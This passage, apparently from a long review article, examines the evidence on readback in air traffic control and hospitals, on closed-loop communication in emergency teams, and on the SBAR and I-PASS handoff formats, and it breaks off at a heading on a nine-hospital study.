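Most of the 55 uncorrected errors are omissions, which the earlier studies did not count, so comparing 4 with 8 is fairer than comparing 4 with 55. Even this comparison is rough, because the often-quoted rates cover wrong directions and places as well as wrong numbers. The totals used to calculate the rates also differ. Cardosi divided by all clearances, including those that pilots never read back, while Prinzo and colleagues seem to have left such messages out. This matters little, because dividing only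 by the en route clearances that pilots did read back would raise Cardosi's rate from 0.8% to 0.9%.

The effect of the definition is even clearer in the same team's next study, *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), which analysed 51 hours of recordings made in 2006 at five en route centres. This time the team kept omissions separate and reserved "readback error" for numbers or words that the pilot had replaced or put in the wrong order. About 71% of pilots' responses were faulty in some way, but in 67% the only fault was an omission, and just 4% contained a readback error.

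Even the 4% is about five times Cardosi's en route figure. The later team had asked for periods with many international flights, which may have raised the rate. Some of the errors involved slang, such as "nineteen zip" for a radio frequency ending in 19.0, and another listener might have scored these differently.

### Why controllers miss wrong readbacks

Controllers hear correct readbacks so often that they come to expect them. Cardosi and colleagues think this may be the most basic reason the check fails, and that people who report incidents perhaps don't mention it because it is too obvious. Experience doesn't solve the problem. One pilot with 27 years of flying wrote that he was finding it easier to hear things in a clearance that were not there.

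The pilot's expectation can cause the original error, too. A tower controller told a crew to "change runway", pausing before and after those words, and cleared them to land on "one six left". The pilot read back a clearance for one six right, the runway he had been expecting. A controller who knows that a clearance differs from what the crew expects can stress or repeat the part that has changed.

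An alert controller can sometimes catch the mistake when a crew hears what it expects to hear. In one report, an approach controller had told a crew to expect runway 18 right, and the crew also knew of construction work on 18 left. When the final controller cleared them for 18 left, the captain read back 18 right. The tower then cleared them to land on 18 right, although the crew later heard about "a little problem" with their approach. Cardosi and colleagues credit the readback with preventing an unauthorised landing.

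Controllers are often doing something else while the pilot is speaking, and may already be thinking about the next clearance or a possible conflict between two other aircraft. One controller missed an error while briefing a replacement and hearing from a supervisor about a runway change. In three of the seven errors that tower controllers missed, the controller's message had ended by telling the pilot to switch to the ground-control frequency, so the tower was about to finish with that aircraft.

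Finding one error can also distract a controller from another. During a training session in heavy traffic, a controller told a crew to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn on leaving 3,000. The pilot read these altitudes back as 13,000 and 2,000. The trainee and instructor corrected the 2,000 but missed the 13,000.

Similar call signs cause a different kind of failure, because a readback can be correct but come from the wrong pilot. At one tower, flights "two-eighteen" and "ten-eighteen" of the same airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, and the other accepted the clearance. Similar call signs were the most common contributing factor in the reports Cardosi and colleagues studied. They appeared in 54% of the 68 cases in which a pilot accepted another aircraft's clearance, and in three of seven reported near mid-air collisions.

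Controllers can warn pilots of a similar call sign on the frequency, but they had done so in only one of the 56 reports that involved similar call signs. Pilots can help by giving their call sign both before and after the readback. On Cardosi's en route and tower tapes, pilots answered about 1% of messages with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and in more than half of these cases neither party corrected it. Nearly all of these mismatches were harmless, since the controller could also identify the aircraft by the pilot's voice and the radar display. But controllers who repeatedly hear harmless mismatches may learn to ignore a call sign even when it matters.

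Finally, the controller may not hear the readback. Two people who transmit at once can block each other, as happened at Tenerife. On a crowded frequency, pilots may also have no gap in which to reply. Prinzo and colleagues' approach control recordings average about one transmission every six seconds. Controllers sometimes respond by issuing a string of instructions to different aircraft without pausing. The pilots then have to remember their own instruction while hearing everyone else's, and they take the lack of a pause to mean that the controller has no time for readbacks.

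### Long messages

A crew can read back only what they remember, and long instructions are harder to remember. Prinzo and colleagues explain this by the limits of verbal working memory, which holds words in mind for immediate use. The sound of a phrase begins to fade after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses it. New words can also displace earlier ones, so a pilot who is still rehearsing a heading may lose the altitude that follows.

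In their approach control recordings, they counted how many topics, such as heading, altitude or speed, each message contained:

| Topics in the message | Readbacks with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 25.7% |

The effect of length appeared only in messages to arriving aircraft, whose crews are busy preparing to land. These figures also include omissions, which become more likely when a message has more items to leave out. The overall correlation between the number of topics and the number of errors was weak, at 0.18, so length alone is a poor guide to which readbacks will fail.

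Cardosi found a similar pattern in en route control, using her stricter definition. Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. If requests for a repeat are also counted as failures, communication failed in 8% of these long clearances, compared with 1% to 3% of the shorter ones. There were only 27 errors, so the 26% represents about seven cases.

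At towers, message length made little difference, and pilots made no errors in reading back messages with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi suggests that pilots already knew roughly what these messages would contain. A crew that regularly uses an airport can treat a familiar taxi route as one item, while a crew new to the airport has to remember each turn. But the same expectations mislead pilots when a message differs from the usual one.

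Speaking speed also matters. Cardosi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Judith Bürki-Cohen in which the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. At 156 words a minute, 5% of instructions led to a readback error or a request for a repeat, compared with 12% at 210 words a minute.

Cardosi and colleagues recommended no more than four instructions per transmission. Prinzo and colleagues later recommended no more than three topics, with route clearances sent separately. They also advised controllers to repeat the names of navigation points, and spell them if necessary, because pilots who asked for a repeat were often unsure of one of these names.

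Busy controllers have a reason to combine several instructions in one message, because it lets them transmit less often. But each failure requires at least two more transmissions, and a partial readback leaves part of the message unchecked. Splitting a message therefore makes most sense when the crew doesn't expect its contents, and less when everyone on the frequency knows the routine.

### Correct readbacks of wrong instructions

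Sometimes the pilot repeats the instruction perfectly and the instruction itself is wrong. Cardosi and colleagues call a controller's failure to notice this a type II hearback error. They found it by searching NASA's database for communication problems reported between July 1991 and May 1996, excluding those caused by equipment. The 386 usable reports contained 407 errors:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
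| The pilot read the message back wrongly and the controller did not correct it | 47% |
| The pilot gave no readback | 25% |
| The pilot read the message back correctly, but the controller had given the wrong instruction (type II) | 18% |
| Other | 10% |

The type II group also includes a few cases where the pilot announced a plan that the controller should have recognised as a problem.

In one of the 73 reports of type II errors, a controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50. The pilot repeated 200, and the controller didn't notice. Another controller cleared an aircraft to 24,000 feet while "thinking all the time" that he had said 28,000. In about a third of these reports, two aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

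The readback gives controllers a second chance to catch their own mistakes, but only if they compare it with their plan for the aircraft. If they compare it with what they remember saying, the two may match even though the instruction was wrong. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check readbacks against their written notes on the flight. Even this check can miss a mistake if the controller has also recorded it. One controller gave an aircraft an altitude intended for another flight and entered the same wrong altitude in the radar system.

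Like Billings and Cheaney's figures, these shares describe reports, not how often each error occurs. When a controller corrects a readback at once, there is usually nothing to report. Altitude was among the items that pilots were least likely to get wrong on the tapes, but it accounted for 47% of the reported readback errors that controllers had failed to correct. An aircraft at the wrong altitude is much more likely to cause a reported incident than one tuned to the wrong frequency.

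A readback cannot reveal that a controller failed to send an instruction, or that a crew misunderstood one it repeated correctly. At Haneda, the coast guard crew read back its instruction correctly and still entered the runway. A crew can also read back an altitude correctly and then forget it or set a different one.

Pilots can weaken the check by relying on it too much. Some who are unsure of a clearance read back their best guess and expect the controller to correct any error. Cardosi warns against this, because a controller who expects a correct readback may well accept the guess. Asking for a repeat requires another transmission, but the controller then knows that the pilot is unsure. In some reports, two pilots disagreed about what they had heard, settled the matter between themselves and then acknowledged the message without reading it back.

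The recordings leave little doubt that readback catches mistakes. En route controllers corrected 24 of the 27 errors that Cardosi's analysts found. But none of these studies measured how many accidents readback prevents. Few wrong readbacks would lead to an accident even if nobody corrected them, because controllers can see the aircraft on radar and crews have instruments and charts. Collisions are far too rare to measure with two days of tape from a handful of facilities. Incident reports can't provide this number either, because they seldom include errors that controllers corrected in time. Regulators are also unlikely to allow a live trial without readback, just as they are unlikely to allow one without standard phraseology.

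## Readback and closed-loop communication in hospitals

American hospitals had to adopt readback in the early 2000s, when the Joint Commission added it to its national patient safety goals. The rule covered spoken orders, such as a drug dose telephoned to a ward, and critical test results, which are abnormal enough that someone must act on them quickly. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a bulletin on reported errors, the receiver writes down the complete order or enters it into a computer, reads it back, and gets confirmation from the person who gave the order or result. Dartmouth Medicine, a medical school's magazine, reported that the rule applied to messages given in person as well as by telephone.

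The main difference from radio readback is that the receiver writes the message down first. A nurse who repeated an order from memory could say "fifteen" correctly and then write "fifty", and everyone who later consulted the chart would see the wrong number. The purpose is to make sure the documented information is accurate, according to *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs* in Today's Hospitalist. The hospital rule also requires an explicit confirmation, whereas a controller who hears a correct readback does not have to reply.

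The two people on a hospital call may also differ in rank, and a nurse who doubts an order has to question a doctor. *The human factor* (Leonard, Graham and Bonacum, 2004) describes safety work at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. It argues that hierarchy often stops people from speaking up, and that staff hint at a problem and hope someone notices. Readback helps a nurse who is unsure what the doctor said, because repeating the order is routine and implies no criticism. It helps less when she heard the order clearly and thinks it is wrong. Kaiser's maternity teams had a separate rule for raising concerns, which required the doctor to come every time a nurse or midwife said "I need you now".

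As on the radio, an order can be read back correctly and still be wrong. The Pennsylvania bulletin describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out, the next day, that it is derived from penicillin. Staff then stopped the drug, and the patient was not harmed. Readback also works poorly when both people leave out an important detail. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) describes a telephone order for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, that resulted in the patient getting the oral liquid instead of the injectable form. A home care nurse injected the liquid, which harmed the patient. Stating the form in the readback might have exposed the misunderstanding.

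Written messages have problems too. AHRQ's *Tool*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's guidance on what it calls the check-back, warns that people may not read emails and texts promptly and that autocorrection can change a message's meaning.

Laboratories vary widely in their use of readback. *Critical insights*, a paper on a haematology laboratory's reporting, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a readback. *Critical values notification*, a survey of laboratories in Nigeria, found that only nine of the 38 that telephoned such results had a readback policy in late 2015.

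### Errors caught on laboratory calls

The most direct evidence that readback catches errors in hospitals comes from *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004). Laboratory staff at three healthcare organisations telephoned critical results and asked the recipient to repeat them. They detected 29 errors in 822 calls, a rate of 3.5%. That is more than four times the rate Cardosi found between pilots and en route controllers, although the two studies may have defined errors differently.

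Asking for the readback and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. Over 822 calls that comes to almost three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected. Readback is worth that time if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment.

Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with six errors in 95 calls. The published abstract gives the rate as 5%, but six in 95 is 6.3%. At the overall rate, 95 calls would have had about three errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

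Barenfanger and colleagues had no comparison group of calls without readback. Without readback, some recipients might have noticed their mistake when they looked at the patient's chart, and others might have treated the patient correctly anyway. The count of 29 errors also excludes any wrong readback that the caller missed. The study therefore shows that readback corrects errors on real calls with little extra effort, but not how much harm it prevents.

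### Helping the receiver remember

Readback may also help a nurse remember a dose and act on it, because saying the dose aloud makes her pay attention to it and rehearse it. This could work even when she heard the dose correctly and the doctor has stopped listening. Readback can catch an error only when someone has made one and the sender notices it. People often confuse these two benefits, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a nurse repeats the wrong dose and nobody corrects her, rehearsal might even make her more likely to remember the wrong dose.

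One team examined the memory effect in 88 simulated emergencies. They gave recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants relevant facts about a patient, then staged a crisis that led the nurse or assistant to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video recordings to note each time someone mentioned one of the facts and whether the anaesthetist read it back, said something else, or said nothing. They then compared these responses with what the anaesthetist had learned.

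Anaesthetists who read a fact back were 8.27 times more likely to know it than those who did not respond, and those who replied in some other way were 3.16 times more likely. Readback was therefore associated with better knowledge than other replies were, but both figures use silence as the baseline, and a doctor who says nothing may not have heard. A fairer test would compare readback directly with "OK" or "thanks".

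The anaesthetists also chose which facts to repeat. They may have repeated the ones they thought important, and people tend to remember important facts whether or not they say them aloud. Researchers could rule this out only by choosing at random which facts the anaesthetist reads back. The result is consistent with readback improving memory, which is plausible given what psychologists know about rehearsal, but the simulation does not isolate that effect. It also does not show how many wrong messages readback corrects.

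### How often emergency teams close the loop

In an emergency, several people work on one patient at once and the leader gives orders aloud. Medical teams learn a three-step form of readback for this, called closed-loop communication. The leader calls out "one milligram of adrenaline, Anna", Anna repeats the order, and the leader confirms it. Ulmer (2022) notes that only some authors include the last step. If it is left out, an observer may count a loop as closed even though the sender never checked the repetition.

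*Communication in interdisciplinary teams* (Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2013) used the strict definition. It recorded 16 six-person trauma teams at a Swedish hospital, working in their own emergency room on a mannequin simulating severe blood loss. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2017) reviewed videos of 89 real emergencies at an American children's trauma centre. PSNet, a patient safety website, summarises observations of 60 teams in real care. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a medical student stood within five feet of the leader during real trauma cases in Milwaukee and recorded what was audible.

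| Study | What had to happen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Härgestam and colleagues | Call-out, repetition and confirmation | 14% of 319 call-outs |
| El-Shafy and colleagues | Audible order to a particular person, repetition and acknowledgement | 26% of 387 orders |
| PSNet | Call-out, check-back and confirmation | 45% of call-outs |
| Ryan and colleagues | Someone audibly repeated the order | 74% of drug orders |

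Ryan and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and El-Shafy's mainly to different definitions. The denominators differ too. A call-out can be an observation meant for the whole room, such as "his pressure is dropping", which doesn't always need a reply. So the Swedish figure does not mean that 86% of instructions went unchecked.

It is still low for people who had just watched a video urging them to close the loop. About three quarters of them had also had trauma team training before, and those with earlier simulation training closed no more loops than those without. However, people who had taken at least two structured trauma courses started about three times as many loops. Surgeons, who led the teams, started about 35 times as many as nursing assistants, presumably in part because leaders give most of the instructions. Teams closed more loops when the leader discussed and negotiated,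 and fewer when the leader mostly gave commands or taught.

Simulations may also overstate how often teams use closed-loop communication. Fornander and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, found a frequency of 3.6% in real emergencies and 7.7% in simulation training. They suspect that people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

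All these counts depend on human observers. AutoCLC, which appeared in January 2026, scores closed-loop communication automatically, and a reliable system of this kind would make larger samples practical. It would also need to record what people repeat and when, because the Milwaukee results show that a repetition can have little value.

Only 14% of the drug orders there included the drug's name, the dose and the route, such as into a vein. Leaders most often left out the route, perhaps because everyone assumed it. If Ryan and colleagues had not required the route, 58% of the orders would have been complete. Some leaders said things like "Give another 50 mcg" without naming a drug. None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the product and the blood type. The study began after an incomplete order led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive, which can endanger later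 pregnancies. Even if a nurse accurately repeats "hang a unit of blood", the readback doesn't establish which blood the leader meant.

Ryan and colleagues also timed 60 of the repetitions and found that 34 came after the patient had received the drug or blood. A nurse who says "fifty given" usefully tells the leader what has happened, but too late to prevent a wrong dose. Ryan and colleagues suggest that nurses repeat the order before carrying it out and report again afterwards, but they did not see anyone do both.

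### Closed loops and faster work

El-Shafy and colleagues also measured how long each order took to complete, 3.85 minutes on average. They report a hazard ratio of 3.6 in favour of closed-loop orders, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 5.3. At any given moment, an unfinished order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop. They describe these orders as completed "3.6 times sooner", which is a looser claim because a hazard ratio compares rates of completion rather than average times. The advantage appeared for drugs, laboratory tests and placing intravenous lines, but not clearly for intravenous fluids.

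They also conclude that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but their results are about speed, and a fast response to a misheard order could do harm. The finding is evidence about whether people act on a message, and only indirectly about whether they remember it.

It also does not establish that closing the loop made anyone faster, because nobody assigned orders at random to open and closed loops. A nurse who is free and has the equipment at hand is more likely both to answer and to finish quickly, and an order that nobody takes up cannot become a closed loop. The repetition may therefore be a sign that someone has already started on the task. Good leaders may close more loops and also run faster teams for other reasons. Some of the benefit may also come from making it clear whose job it is, since the definition required the leader to direct the order to a particular person.

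*Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025), a review of eight studies, describes a set of real paediatric emergencies in which teams scored better on teamwork when the leader stopped to summarise the situation aloud. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same leaders appearing more than once. The leaders who gave summaries may simply have been better leaders.

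A second analysis of the Swedish recordings gives mixed evidence on whether closed-loop communication speeds up decisions. Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2016), in *Trauma teams and time to early management*, measured how long the same 16 teams took to decide that the patient needed surgery. Teams whose leaders started more loops tended to decide earlier (hazard ratio 3.88), but the confidence interval, 1.02 to 14.69, barely excluded no effect. Teams whose other members started more loops tended to decide later or not at all (hazard ratio 0.23). The fastest team completed one loop and decided in 239 seconds. Two teams completed seven loops each and reached no decision in the 15 minutes allowed.

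Härgestam and colleagues suggest that too much communication from team members may have overloaded the team. Alternatively, some teams may have talked more because they were in difficulty. Only eight teams reached a decision, which is far too few to choose between these explanations.

Aaberg and colleagues conclude that leaders' communication significantly affects team performance. But all eight studies they reviewed were observational, and they had to drop a planned meta-analysis partly because they found no randomised trials. Only one study, of 441 patients with dangerously low blood pressure at 19 trauma centres, measured deaths. It found that better leadership and communication scores were associated with faster progress to the next phase of care but not with lower mortality. The scores covered much more than closed-loop communication, so the result is weak evidence for or against readback.

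### Training people to do it

Researchers have had more success randomising training than randomising readback itself. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a systematic review from February 2026, reports that communication improved in eight studies after training with structured debriefing and feedback, including more frequent use of closed loops. The review rates the certainty of the evidence on behaviour as moderate. In many of the studies, the people scoring the teams may have known who had received the training, which could have influenced their scores.

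*Simulation in the Development of Non-Technical Skills in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a scoping review from October 2026, describes a Korean trial in which researchers randomly assigned 115 doctors and nurses to a standard life-support course or the same course plus training in standard communication tools. The extra training improved decision-making and awareness of the situation, but made no significant difference to how clearly people communicated.

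A more unusual approach is to blindfold the leader, who then has to rely on spoken replies to know, for example, whether someone has started chest compressions. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a randomised pilot study published in January 2025, tested this in veterinary resuscitation training. It measured how often people closed the loop, so even a large increase would not show whether the extra loops catch wrong doses or help anyone remember the right ones.

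## SBAR and I-PASS in clinical handoffs

Readback cannot supply a fact that nobody mentions, such as a blood test still pending when a doctor goes off shift. Hospitals have therefore adopted formats that fix the order of topics in longer messages. The two best known are SBAR, which began with urgent calls from nurses to doctors, and I-PASS, which a group of paediatricians designed for handoffs between doctors at shift changes.

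### Where SBAR came from

Doug Bonacum, who gave SBAR its name, describes its origins in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's interview series *Profiles in Improvement* (2008). His account differs slightly from the statement, common in articles on SBAR, that the US Navy developed it. Bonacum spent eight years in the Navy's submarine force and later took charge of safety at Kaiser Permanente. In 2002 he sat in on a safety training session for maternity staff. The nurses complained that doctors didn't respond to what the nurses thought were strong recommendations over the telephone, while the doctors complained that the nurses rambled and that they usually couldn't tell what the nurse wanted.

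Bonacum thought of how a junior member of a submarine crew would tell a senior officer something urgent. The junior would describe the situation, give a little background, offer an assessment and recommend an action. Bonacum calls this "a technique that I later labeled as SBAR" and says he doesn't remember exactly when he thought of the acronym.

On this account, the habit came from the Navy, while the name and the training came from Kaiser. Other early sources are consistent with this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (2017) credits Bonacum and his colleagues Michael Leonard and Suzanne Graham with developing the tool, and describes it as adapted from the Navy. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan's *SBAR* (2004), a one-page poster, names Kaiser as the original developer. None of them cites a Navy manual or course that set out the four headings. Kaiser has an interest in taking the credit.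 Bonacum was also recalling his own service many years later, so his story doesn't establish how other crews gave their briefings.

The submarine had fixed wording for some purposes. Bonacum recalls that anyone at the door of the nuclear plant's control room could say only "Permission to enter", and the people inside could answer only "Enter" or "Wait". SBAR fixes the order of the topics but leaves the wording to the speaker, so it is more like an agenda than standard phraseology.

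SBAR spread quickly. OSF Healthcare, a hospital group in Illinois and Michigan, started phasing in the format in 2002, according to Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff*. OSF gave its clinicians pocket cards, put laminated sheets beside the telephones and had staff practise on made-up cases. Bonacum had not expected SBAR to be used much beyond maternity care, but by 2008 his colleagues were using it to write emails.

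### One call, told two ways

Leonard and colleagues trace the problem on these calls to training. Nursing schools teach students to describe a patient broadly, as a story, and nurses often recall being told that they "don't make diagnoses". Doctors learn to get to the point. So the nurse describes everything she has seen and leaves the conclusion to the doctor, who waits impatiently to hear what she wants.

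Suppose that a nurse rings a sleeping doctor at three in the morning about Mrs Hall, who had a hip replacement two days ago. She might say:

> "Sorry to wake you. It's about Mrs Hall, who had her hip done on Monday. She's been doing well. She walked to the bathroom yesterday with the physiotherapist. She didn't eat much supper, and her daughter thought she was a bit quiet. She's diabetic, but her sugars have been fine. She rang at half past two because she couldn't get comfortable, so I sat her up, and she did seem short of breath. Her oxygen was 86 and her pulse is quite fast. I've put some oxygen on. I just thought I should let you know."

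The nurse's report is accurate and includes everything important that she knows. But she mentions the dangerous finding near the end, when the doctor may have already decided that the call is routine, and she doesn't ask for anything. "Keep an eye on her" would be a natural reply from the doctor.

The same call in SBAR might go as follows. The middle column gives the prompts on Kaiser's poster, slightly shortened.

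| Slot | Prompt | What the nurse says |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is going on now | "Mrs Hall on the orthopaedic ward became short of breath half an hour ago. Her oxygen saturation was 86% and her pulse is 125." |
| Background | What has happened | "She's 70 and had a hip replacement two days ago. Her breathing was normal until tonight." |
| Assessment | What you think is going on | "I'm worried that she has a clot in her lung." |
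| Recommendation | What you want done | "I need you to come and see her now." |

The doctor now knows from the first few words that something is wrong, and can listen to the rest with that in mind. The call is also much shorter, because the nurse has left out the details about the supper, the daughter and the diabetes.

That saving depends on the nurse deciding what the problem was before choosing which facts to report. If Mrs Hall's quietness that evening was an early sign of something else, a doctor who hears the second version can't notice it. Leonard and colleagues see the extra thinking as a benefit, since the caller has to work out an assessment and a solution before calling. It probably is for most calls, but the format also passes part of the doctor's work to the nurse.

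People also differ over what the third slot is for. Leonard and colleagues define it as what the caller thinks the problem is. Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, describe it as the place for vital signs, recent laboratory results and other data, which "can include" a provisional diagnosis. A nurse who follows the second description can fill the slot with numbers without saying what she thinks the problem is.

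### The recommendation

Bonacum considers the recommendation the most important of the four parts. In the Navy, it let someone of low rank propose an action while leaving the senior officer free to say no. It does something similar in a hospital, where a nurse who tells a doctor what to do may seem to be overstepping. If everyone expects a recommendation, she is only completing the message. In an example from Leonard and colleagues, the nurse tells the doctor that she thinks the patient has a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and needs a chest tube. A nurse taught not to make diagnoses needs a fair amount of freedom to say that.

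The recommendation also helps the doctor, even if it is wrong. If a nurse suggests another dose of painkiller for Mrs Hall, the doctor learns that the nurse thinks the problem is pain, and can correct her. A list of observations would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

A slot for the recommendation doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. John Whittington, OSF's patient safety officer, told Relias Media that staff there took to SBAR quickly but hesitated to give doctors recommendations. OSF encouraged its doctors to ask for one if the nurse didn't offer it.

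An audit at a teaching hospital in Khartoum, *The Use of the Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation (SBAR) Form*, points the same way. It covered handoffs of children who needed close monitoring, for two weeks before and two weeks after a week of training. Before the training, staff hardly filled in any of the form. Afterwards, they completed the situation section in 89% of cases and the background in 84%, but the assessment in only 66% and the recommendation in 70%. The staff were doctors, so a nurse's fear of overstepping can't be the whole explanation. Stating a judgement may be harder than reporting facts, whatever the speaker's rank.

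Leonard and colleagues warn that a hospital should not make the doctor's response depend on how well the nurse argues, a point SBAR training material tends to omit. Experienced nurses often recognise that a patient is deteriorating before they can name the problem, when they can't yet make a concise, cogent case. The paper cites an Australian study in which emergency teams cut cardiac arrests in hospital by 65%. The first criterion for calling a team was that a staff member was worried. Kaiser's maternity units therefore combined SBAR with their "I need you now" rule, so a nurse there can say "Something's wrong, I'm not sure what it is" and still get help. SBAR could do harm in a hospital where doctors treated a missing assessment as a reason not to come.

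Not every call needs all four parts of SBAR. Whittington points out that if a doctor has asked to hear a laboratory result as soon as it arrives, the nurse can just call and give it.

### The evidence for SBAR

Müller and colleagues looked for studies that focused mainly on SBAR, introduced it into ordinary clinical work, and measured what happened to patients. By January 2017 there were only 11. These studies measured 26 outcomes, from falls to deaths. Eight improved significantly. Another 11 seemed to improve, but the studies did not report a statistical test for them. Six did not change significantly, and one, the number of falls at a rehabilitation clinic, seemed to get worse.

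The figures people quote most often come from one of the eight, a 2013 Belgian study by De Meester and colleagues. They trained nurses on 16 hospital wards to use SBAR when calling a doctor about a deteriorating patient, and compared the ten months before the training with the ten months after. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions. Unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000, and calls to the cardiac arrest team did not change significantly.

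This may have happened because nurses described the problem more clearly, doctors came sooner, and patients who would have died on the ward went to intensive care in time. But the number of deaths was small. The study covered about 37,000 admissions, so if the two periods were of similar size, the rates correspond to roughly 18 deaths before the training and six after. There were no comparison wards without the training, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. It is also uncertain how many nurses changed what they said. De Meester and colleagues checked the records of patients who had died unexpectedly or suffered another serious event, and found all four SBAR elements in 4% of them before the training and 35% after. Nurses may have used the format on the telephone without writing it down, but the records can't confirm that.

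Müller and colleagues count the rise in intensive care admissions as one of the eight significant improvements, but elsewhere in the review they give intensive care admission as an example of the adverse outcomes they were looking for. Either reading is defensible, since an early transfer may save a patient and a late one may mean that the ward missed something. The count drops to seven if the rise in admissions is not treated as an improvement.

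The other results are mixed. One hospital reported that after it introduced SBAR, its mortality fell by 11% and its bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 83%. It seems unlikely that an order of topics could have prevented most of those infections. The hospital was probably improving several things at once, so some of the other gains may also have had little to do with SBAR. At the rehabilitation clinic, falls increased but serious falls decreased. Müller and colleagues suggest that the staff may have become more aware of falls and started reporting the minor ones.

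Two studies tested SBAR in nursing homes for calls about residents whose condition had changed. One found large reductions in avoidable hospital admissions over six months, and the other found no significant difference over 20 months. Neither recorded how often the nurses used the format, so they may have stopped using it.

Only one of the 11 studies was a randomised trial, and Müller and colleagues rated it as the strongest. In that trial, nursing home nurses used SBAR when they telephoned doctors about managing residents' warfarin, a blood thinner. Residents' blood stayed within the target clotting range 4.5% more of the time than in the comparison homes. Müller and colleagues give the confidence interval as 3.1% to 8.7%, but an interval centred on 4.5% would begin at about 0.3%. The lower figure probably has a misplaced decimal point, which would make the gain less certain than it looks.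 The trial's main outcome, the number of preventable injuries from warfarin, did not differ significantly.

Müller and colleagues rated one other study as moderate and the remaining nine as weak. In their abstract they nevertheless report "moderate evidence" that SBAR makes patients safer, while in the discussion they call the quality of the evidence low, which fits the ratings better. They also worry that hospitals that adopt SBAR may stop looking for improvements in communication because they believe they have solved the problem.

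A small experiment casts doubt on whether SBAR improves even the message itself. In *Evaluation of a problem-specific SBAR tool to improve after-hours nurse-physician phone communication*, 20 pairs of nurses and doctors made simulated calls. Each nurse passed on six written cases, three using SBAR and three in their usual way. SBAR did not improve communication. In both conditions, nurses often left out relevant information and doctors often failed to ask for it. A study of 20 pairs could easily miss a modest benefit, but this was a randomised comparison of the format itself, which is rare in this literature.

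Newer reviews have not changed the conclusions much. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* covers handoffs within a hospital unit, with research up to mid-2024. It adds two studies of SBAR to the earlier reviews and rates the evidence that SBAR improves patient outcomes as low certainty. It also discusses a 2021 review of 28 controlled trials in which staff or students learned SBAR. Ten of these trials measured clinical outcomes, but none also measured whether people followed the format or communicated more clearly, so the researchers could not tell whether better communication caused any improvement in outcomes.

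*The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 13 studies, reports much larger benefits. For communication and handover skills, a randomly chosen result with SBAR had roughly a 76% chance of being better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. But the studies were observational, mostly before-and-after comparisons, and the reviewers strongly suspected publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Staff who have just learned a format may also score well because the assessor is looking for that format.

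### I-PASS, slot by slot

SBAR suits a caller who wants somebody to act on one problem. But at a change of shift, a doctor going home may have a dozen patients to pass on, most of whom need nothing at that moment, and the doctor taking over will be responsible for all of them through the night. Unlike SBAR, I-PASS has a place for jobs still to do, for what might go wrong later, and for a reply from the listener.

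Here is how the doctor who treated Mrs Hall might hand her over that evening:

| Slot | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "Mrs Hall is the one I'm most worried about." |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | "She's 70 and had a hip replacement on Monday. She became breathless last night, and a scan showed a clot in her lung. She's on heparin and her oxygen is back to 94%." |
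| Action list | Jobs for the next shift | "Her heparin blood test is due at ten. Please check it and adjust the dose." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen and what to do about it | "If her blood pressure drops, call intensive care. If the wound starts bleeding, stop the heparin and ring the surgeon." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The listener sums up | "So I check the heparin test at ten, and call intensive care if her pressure falls. And if she bleeds, I stop the heparin before I ring the surgeon?" |

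I-PASS starts with illness severity, just as SBAR starts with the situation, so that the incoming doctor knows which patients need the most attention before hearing the details.

When researchers scored written handoffs in the main trial of I-PASS, they did not count a blank action list as complete. The outgoing doctor had to list the jobs or state that there was nothing to do, and had to give a contingency plan or state that no problems were likely. This rule is useful because the reader cannot tell whether a blank space means there are no jobs or the writer forgot them.

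The contingency plan also means that if a patient is bleeding at four in the morning, the next doctor doesn't have to work out what a colleague who knew her had already thought through at six in the evening. SBAR can include such advice, but the format doesn't require it.

In the final step of I-PASS, the receiver restates the main points rather than repeating the handoff word for word, and has an obvious chance to ask a question.

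### The nine-hospital study

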